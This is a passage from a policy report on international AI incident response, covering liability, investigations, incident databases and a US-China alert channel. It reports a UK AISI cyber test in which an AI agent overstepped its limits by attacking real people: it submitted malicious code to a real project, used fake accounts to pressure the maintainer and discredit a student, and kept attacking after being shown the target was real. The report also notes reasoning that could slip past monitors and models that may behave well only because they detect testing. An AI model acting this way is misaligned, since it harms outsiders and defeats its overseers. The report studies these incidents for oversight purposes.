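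Someone who wins a case at home may collect nothing if the developer has no assets there. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 lets courts enforce one another's rulings, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it, and the convention excludes privacy claims.

International aviation has a better arrangement. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, a passenger injured on an international flight can usually sue in their home country if the airline flies there. The airline must pay proven losses up to roughly $200,000 even if it was not at fault. An AI treaty could similarly let people sue a developer in any country where it sells its models, and require developers to carry insurance. Some developers might then avoid small countries, where the legal costs would outweigh the revenue. A low ceiling on no-fault payments would reduce that risk while still covering a hospital bill.

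Until something of this kind exists, the most practical claim is often against the local deployer. The Kenyan family could sue the pharmacy, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would spare the family a foreign lawsuit, but it may ruin a small pharmacy if its contract limits what the developer owes.

### Two investigations of one British test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the activity within minutes. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

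In ten of the institute's 122 runs of its challenge, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, had already helped protect the project by warning the maintainer about the code, and the model tried to discredit him through another fake account, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports.

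Repair went well, largely because the damage was small and AISI had a record of everything the agents did. AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, about the incident before publishing its report on 4 August. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users whom the model had contacted. AISI found no real-world harm. If the code had spread, victims would have had trouble deciding whom to sue. A claim against AISI in an American court would first have had to overcome foreign governments' usual immunity there.

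AISI and Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour separately and published their findings on 23 October. They agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the complete transcripts and a larger group read versions without sensitive details. AISI also had the model's full written reasoning and could run the model again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes what this access made possible.

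In August, AISI could not say how far the model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment just before it submitted the code. They added evidence to the summary it was working from, showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and simulated everything that followed so that nobody could be harmed. With 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

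An honest mistake therefore explains little of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish its task. This matters to other developers because a monitoring system that relies on such reasoning may miss the danger. Anthropic had found that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident.

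In a second experiment, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the problem was confined to one model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

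Having two investigations also exposed a disagreement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they differ on whether better training explains the improvement in newer models. Newer models may instead behave well because they detect that they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence can't separate the two explanations. Results also depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an earlier Anthropic assessment that found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1. A government that had seen only one of these results could have badly misjudged the model.

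AISI had no information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it could only suggest that the training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. Both investigators also had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic had made the model and AISI had left it with internet access, switched off the usual safeguards and failed to watch the runs as they happened. AISI has therefore given the transcripts and access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

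Preparing for an outside review can help a developer find incidents it overlooked. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts of its earlier incidents for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January, of a Claude model getting into someone else's systems. The company then widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no others of similar severity, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

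### What another country would have learned

A government without its own access to the model could have read AISI's public account one week after the discovery and the analysis of the cause twelve weeks later. This disclosure was quick and unusually detailed. The government could then have copied AISI's remedies, such as tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and searched its own old tests for similar behaviour. AISI searched about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

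But unless AISI shared more in private, the other government could not have tested either AISI's explanation or Anthropic's. It would not have had the complete transcripts, and it would have needed an invitation from Anthropic to use Mythos 5.

Britain's own access isn't secure. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), though AISI did have the model for its October investigation. A country that depends on a developer's goodwill can't know whether it will be able to investigate the next incident.

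### Who should lead when several countries are involved

Civil aviation has had rules for decades on who investigates an accident. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, though it may hand the work to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative with access to the evidence. A country whose citizens died may send an expert. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, and courts decide separately who was to blame.

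After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation. French specialists extracted the data from the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. The Americans disagreed with parts of the final report and published their objections, so readers could compare the two views, much as they can with the reports from AISI and Anthropic.

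The rule about location doesn't transfer well to AI. The pharmacy chatbot harmed children in many countries at once, so no single country is the site of the accident. The victims' governments have the strongest reason to investigate, but they can't compel a foreign developer to hand over training records. The country that hosts the data centre may have little connection to the case beyond some server logs. The developer's home government has the most power to obtain evidence, but it may also be the least willing to embarrass the company.

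If the fault is in the model, the developer's home country should usually lead the investigation, because investigators are unlikely to find the cause without the developer's records. Affected countries should have the right to send representatives, propose tests and publish a dissent. To protect secrets, the investigation could adapt the terms that AISI and Anthropic agreed, by letting a few people from each country read everything and giving a larger group edited copies. If the fault lies mainly in how a local organisation used the model, that organisation's country should lead instead.

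In some cases the work will have to be divided. In the Medicare breach, Australia was best placed to investigate the flaw in its portal, and American authorities to examine OpenAI's conduct. The British test needs a lead investigator from outside both AISI and Anthropic. METR can fill that role as long as both cooperate, but as a private organisation, it can't force either to answer.

If the home government refuses to investigate, the affected countries should be able to choose another leader from among themselves after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. They could still collect evidence from deployers and hospitals and test the public version of the model. They could also make the developer's cooperation a condition of selling in their markets. This would put pressure on the developer if the EU did it, but probably not if a small country did it alone.

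### How lessons reach other developers

Most people learn about AI incidents from the press, and the main public databases also rely on press reports. Sean McGregor, an American researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 after seeing how aviation learned from its accidents. Anyone can submit cases to it. By September 2024 it had 759 incidents (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*). A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had 1,009.

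The OECD plans to open its news-based monitor to submissions from the public. It drew up its common reporting framework by studying four existing collections and classification schemes and narrowing 88 possible criteria to 29, according to OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. The mandatory criteria include what happened, the type of harm, its severity and how the AI system was involved. The others include the economic setting and the system's inputs and outputs.

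McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says the OECD's framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Common standards would let a regulator in Brazil combine its records with Japan's and notice that the same model appears in both.

But standards can't supply facts that nobody has disclosed. The January 2026 incident that Anthropic found while preparing for METR's review could not have appeared in a press-based database until the company revealed it in September. Near misses seldom make the news, and incidents in countries with few technology reporters may never be covered. Press reports are most useful for identifying who was harmed and which company was involved, but they seldom explain what went wrong inside the model.

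When Agarwal and Nene compared two incident databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, neither had a field for an incident's cause, its severity or the version of the software. Their other fields were too different to combine easily. AIAAIC also listed smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which Agarwal and Nene argue was not an AI incident. Both databases may have improved since then, but an editor with only a newspaper article still can't record an incident's cause.

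Developers could fill many of these gaps. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but he says this has largely not happened. He blames the same fear of lawsuits that discourages companies from reporting incidents to regulators. Companies have faced greater legal risk since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending at the time. McGregor suggests that companies' lawyers should turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing liability.

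His suggestion would help a company's own engineers, but it could deny victims the proof they need and keep rival developers from learning from the incident. American aviation handles this conflict better. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and courts hearing claims for damages may use the facts it has gathered but not its conclusions. A similar rule for AI could protect an investigator's analysis while leaving the conversation logs and test results available to the people harmed.

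McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already share information about software flaws and companies object less. That would cover the British test and the Medicare breach but not the Grok images or the pharmacy chatbot, whose victims need a public record at least as much. McGregor hopes governments will later collect such cases too. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define both safety and security incidents.

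A useful record of the pharmacy case would include the model version, the languages affected, the change that introduced the error and a test that would have caught it. Another developer could run that test on its own chatbot the same day. A newspaper is unlikely to have any of these details, so the developer or an official investigator would have to provide them.

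## Which body could coordinate the response internationally?

Someone would have to get that test to developers in other countries, but no organisation is responsible for doing so. Several international bodies work on AI, but they mostly write standards, compare test results or hold discussions. The United States and China have agreed to open a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which could help but would leave out every other government.

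### What a coordinator could do

"Coordinator" can refer to jobs that differ greatly in cost and in how much power governments have to give up. The table lists them from least to most demanding, using the pharmacy chatbot as the example.

| Function | What it would mean for the pharmacy chatbot | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list | The regulator that hears of the overdoses can look up whom to call abroad | The UN's directory of cyber contacts |
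| Message relay | One warning reaches all forty countries | The WHO's alerts to national focal points |
| Verification | Someone asks the developer and other governments whether the reports are true | The WHO's requests to governments |
| Technical help | Specialists test the chatbot in the affected languages | The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve |
| Public warning | Pharmacies and parents hear directly from the coordinator | CERT-EU's public alerts |
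| Declaration of an emergency | The coordinator announces that the incident needs joint action | The WHO Director-General's declarations |
| Binding orders | The developer must withdraw the faulty version everywhere | The European Commission's powers, within the EU only |

A contact list needs little more than someone to call the numbers every few months and check that they still work. A relay needs staff at all hours, and probably translators. Verification is much harder, because only the developer and a few hospitals have the facts. If the coordinator could question only governments, it would often have to wait while they sought answers from the company. It would therefore need either a direct line to each major developer or national laws that make developers answer quickly.

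Proposals for responding to AI incidents mostly involve the lighter functions. Some would give every country an AI contact point that can receive warnings at any hour. Gomez and colleagues assume in their criteria that someone can pass on alerts, offer help and bring countries together when an incident escalates, which comes close to declaring an emergency. Binding orders appear mainly in plans for a treaty to limit the most powerful AI systems, and those plans focus more on preventing a catastrophe than on responding to incidents.

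Leaving binding orders out makes sense for now. Governments could spend years arguing over who may give them, and in 2026 responders lacked information more often than authority. In July, OpenAI was willing to stop its agents but didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face.

### Three ways to organise it

A central secretariat like the WHO's would suit the pharmacy case best, because its staff could connect the scattered reports of overdoses. It could also act on unofficial reports when a government keeps quiet, and would serve small states as readily as large ones.

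The main objection to an international secretariat is that it would need the consent of the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*. His objection doesn't strictly apply to a secretariat that only passed on warnings, since it would not be a regulator. But the WHO can't give governments orders either, and the United States still withdrew from it. China is more open to a new institution and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, but that location is unlikely to make the United States more willing to join.

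A network of equals, like the one that links the CSIRTs, needs no treaty, so AI security institutes and developers' security teams could start exchanging warnings next month. Such a network works best when many people can act independently and the fix is easy to share, as with the PHP flaws. If a developer found that an attack got past its model's safeguards, it could warn the others within hours, before any government had decided how serious the problem was.

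Networks depend on trust, however, which is weakest between the countries that may most need to talk. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine, and a network of AI institutes could split the same way. Members also don't have to answer one another, so one that fears embarrassment can stay silent about an incident, and the others may never find out.

Direct lines between the few states that host leading developers avoid some of these problems. If investigators traced a stolen American model to servers in China, a message from Washington to Beijing would reach the only government that could order them shut down. Two governments can also agree on a procedure much faster than 193 can. But the countries where people are being harmed may be left out, and either government may stop using the line during a political dispute, when it is needed most.

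In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries already had a telephone link, so the obstacle was political. Officials may be less willing to close a channel they use every week for routine messages than one they save for emergencies, because both sides would lose something.

### The existing candidates

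Four groups of institutions could take on part of the work.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Staff | Part in AI incidents so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Improve the testing of advanced AI | Ten founding members, including the US, UK and EU but not China | Specialists employed by the national institutes | None publicly known as a network |
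| OECD | Research, definitions and voluntary standards | Nearly 40 countries, mostly rich democracies | A permanent secretariat, but no emergency service | Collects and classifies press reports |
| UN digital office, scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advice, scientific assessment and discussion | Open to all 193 UN member states | A small office and 40 outside experts | None publicly known |
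| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | The 27 EU countries | More than 125 people in 2025 | Receives reports and questions developers |

The International Network has the most relevant skills. Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. A year later they gave it its present name, which emphasizes measurement rather than safety. The change suggests that its members don't currently see it as an emergency service. But they have tested models together, including in several languages, so they have practice at the kind of testing needed to check whether the pharmacy chatbot's repair works in Swahili as well as English.

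The network could add incident response without a treaty. Its founding members are spread across Australia, Japan, Singapore, Kenya, Europe and North America, so they could take turns on duty and cover the whole day without anyone working at night. Access would be harder to arrange, because most of the institutes see models only with developers' permission, and a developer in trouble may be reluctant to let ten governments examine its records. The network would also be of little help with an incident at a Chinese developer, because China is not a member.

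The OECD has already drafted much of the paperwork, including the definition of an AI incident and the common reporting criteria. It would be well suited to maintaining the alert format and a shared archive of past incidents. It is poorly suited to emergencies because its monitor can take days to process an event and its staff have no tradition of answering urgent calls. China and most African countries are not members, but the OECD also runs the Global Partnership on AI, which extends its reach somewhat by including India and Brazil.

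The United Nations, by contrast, includes almost every country, but its AI bodies are new and have no operational role. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise research once a year and may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which supports both bodies and advises the Secretary-General, dates from January 2025.

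A panel that reports once a year can't help on the day of an incident, but it could study a series of incidents afterwards. The UN's most useful contribution might be a contact list. It already keeps a directory for cyber incidents and could add an AI contact for each state at little cost. The United States might resist even that. It was one of two states that voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

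The EU AI Office is the only one of the four with legal powers over developers. It received OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach and has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the office when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

This makes the office a regional coordinator in practice. For an incident that affects France, Poland and Spain, it could compare the reports and make one set of demands to the company. But it has no duty to warn Kenya or Japan, and those countries have no say in its demands. Developers may also be slower to share uncertain early warnings with an office that can fine them. Having separate staff within the office receive these warnings, without passing them to the enforcement team, would reduce developers' fear of fines, but the separation might be hard to maintain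 in a serious case.

### How the US-China channel came about

The idea of a hotline for AI comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to deliver and translate, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. The "red telephone", as it became known, was a teleprinter, because written messages are easier to translate accurately and harder to misunderstand. In 2023, experts brought together by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, considered crisis hotlines as one way to reduce the risk of conflict over AI.

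American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting created a way to report AI incidents.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the present channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks left out American controls on chip exports, the most divisive AI issue between the two countries. That probably helped, because neither country had to make concessions on chips to agree to an alert system.

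The White House announced the summit's AI agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China confirmed it the next day. Earlier on the 25th, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, and had urged the two governments to talk regularly.

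The official American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. These are called "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the older term, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

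The two names probably refer to the same technology, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a future system far more capable than any human. An official who read the American text that way could conclude that the agreement does not cover today's models, so a sentence listing the systems it covers would help.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. This arrangement may matter for AI too, because if an AI agent attacked a military network, the officers on duty might use the military line before the civilian one.

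Bessent gave the fullest public description of the US-China AI channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's text. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. But he warned against illusions about their differences, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

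The table shows how much the governments had settled in public by late November.

| Point | Position |
|---|---|
| Existence of a channel | Both governments have agreed to set one up |
| Subject | Serious incidents involving either country's models |
| Threshold for an alert | Not public |
| Time limit | "Prompt" in Bessent's account, with no number of hours |
| Start date | None announced |
| Who answers | Not public |
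| What the recipient must do | Not public |

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the threshold was missing. Bessent's speech gave neither a threshold nor a start date, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports. The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but by the 17th neither government had announced a date.

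Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report on his remarks, mentions no progress on the alert channel. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

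### Would anyone believe the message?

A government that receives an alert has to find it convincing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* describes an argument by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He fears that the United States or China could mistake a technical failure for an attack, because they have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond to one.

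If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, China would have seen a fast, skilful intrusion from American servers on a Saturday, with no explanation. A message saying that the attackers were escaped test agents would have sounded like an excuse. Evidence that the company could check for itself, such as the server addresses and a list of the passwords the agents had stolen, would have made the message more convincing.

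Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to the same EconoTimes report. Server addresses would qualify. Exchanges about minor incidents would also let each side learn how the other words its messages and whether its claims are accurate, before either has to rely on them in a serious incident.

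But an American warning could have arrived far too late. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the main attack on Hugging Face, and until then the US government would have had no warning to send. Even after that, no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government. The United States has promised to alert China to events that American companies may not have to report to the US government. China may be better prepared on this point, since its cybersecurity rules give most operators only hours to report a serious incident to the authorities.

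Both countries could reduce the delay by letting the victim's government make first contact. China could send the technical signs of an unexplained attack and ask whether any American developer recognised them, and Washington could ask the few companies whose models are capable of such an attack. Bessent described governments using the line to warn each other about their own models, but he didn't say whether a government could also use it to ask about an attack.

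In 2013 the United States and Russia made a similar arrangement, agreeing to exchange messages about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications, which are staffed at all hours. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but it didn't undo the earlier hacking and leaking of emails, and the Russian government continued to deny any part in it.

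### What two countries leave out

A communication line between Washington and Beijing would have helped little with most of the incidents of 2026. The Medicare breach, the British test and the Grok images all involved countries besides the United States and China, and the pharmacy chatbot would too. American or Chinese officials might eventually contact some of those countries' governments, but the announced agreement doesn't entitle those governments to be told.

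The channel also leaves out developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral. This gap is small now because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, but it would grow if other countries caught up.

Published weights create a larger gap. Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their strongest models, and anyone can run a copy. If criminals in Brazil used one to attack hospitals in Portugal, the Chinese government and the developer might both be unaware of it. It isn't clear whether such an attack would count as an incident involving a Chinese model. An alert would be more useful if the developer had found a dangerous ability in the model after release, but every country with a copy would need that alert, not just the United States.

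Deliberate operations also fall outside the channel, because neither government would use it to report its own spying. Either government could still use it to complain or demand an explanation.

A clause on third countries would fix part of the problem. Each government could promise to warn any other state that an incident was likely to affect, or at least let the recipient of an alert do so. Both governments would probably insist on removing details that might expose intelligence sources or help attackers. They might also share less with each other if they knew other countries would receive the information. That risk seems acceptable for a warning such as "replace these stolen keys", which can only help the countries that receive it.

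### Protocols before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in a Chatham House study that governments should draft protocols before a crisis, because officials who have never discussed these matters will find it hard to settle them during an emergency. A draft can be useful even if not every government has signed it, because it will be ready when an incident makes governments willing to adopt it.

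The history of nuclear safety supports the argument. Governments could adopt treaties on early notification and emergency assistance within months of Chernobyl partly because negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines that experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Few governments had paid much attention to those guidelines before the accident.

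The comparison is discouraging in one way, because the treaties came too late for Chernobyl itself. Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. A draft treaty that no country has adopted helps more with the second disaster than the first, unless at least a few countries agree to use it on a trial basis.

For AI, a protocol of two or three pages would be enough to begin with. It could settle the following points:

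- which office in each country may send an alert, and which must answer
- which events always require one, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights
- what the first message must contain, even if the cause is still unknown
- how soon the recipient must confirm that a person has read it
- whom the recipient may tell, perhaps using the Traffic Light Protocol's labels
- who speaks to the public, and when

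For the stolen weights, the first message might give the model's name, the time of the theft, the hardware a thief would need to run the model and the signs that a cloud provider should look for. It would not need to name a suspect. If the message had an amber label, the recipient could not pass the signs to cloud providers that are not its clients. Officials would do better to discover this restriction in an exercise than during a real incident.

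The contact points meant to answer at any hour are the part of the plan most likely to exist in name only. Even some of the health focal points surveyed in 2019 could not answer urgent messages around the clock. A small country with few AI specialists could give the job to its CSIRT, whose staff are used to urgent calls, and ask an AI institute abroad for technical advice. The person who answers needs to know which minister, regulator or hospital network to alert, but doesn't need to understand how a model works.

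### Common rules or connected systems?

Participants in the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society's series of meetings on AI and law, disagreed about how similar national systems have to be. Some wanted harmonisation, or common rules, so that the same events count as serious in every country. Others preferred interoperability, where each country keeps its own rules but its systems can exchange reports with the rest.

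Common rules would most clearly benefit developers and victims. A company that sells one model in fifty countries could file one report instead of having its lawyers check fifty definitions while the incident continues. A patient's protection would also depend less on where they live. But agreement might take many years, and governments could reach it by adopting the narrowest definition anyone would accept. California's very high thresholds could then become the world standard.

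Connecting different reporting systems is quicker because countries would need to agree only on a few fields that every report contains, such as the model's version, the kind of harm, the places affected and how certain the facts are. The CVE catalogue already does something like this for software flaws, across countries with very different laws.

But connected reporting systems can share only the reports that somebody has made. After the theft of weights in California, a connected system could pass the developer's report from Brussels to Sacramento, but there might be no report to pass on if the developer had never signed the EU's voluntary code.

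The two sides could therefore compromise. Governments could connect their existing systems for the great majority of incidents and agree on common rules only for the three events, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, that trigger immediate escalation under the criteria by Gomez and colleagues. Even governments that disagree about speech, privacy or the proper size of the state have good reason to want to be notified of any of these events.
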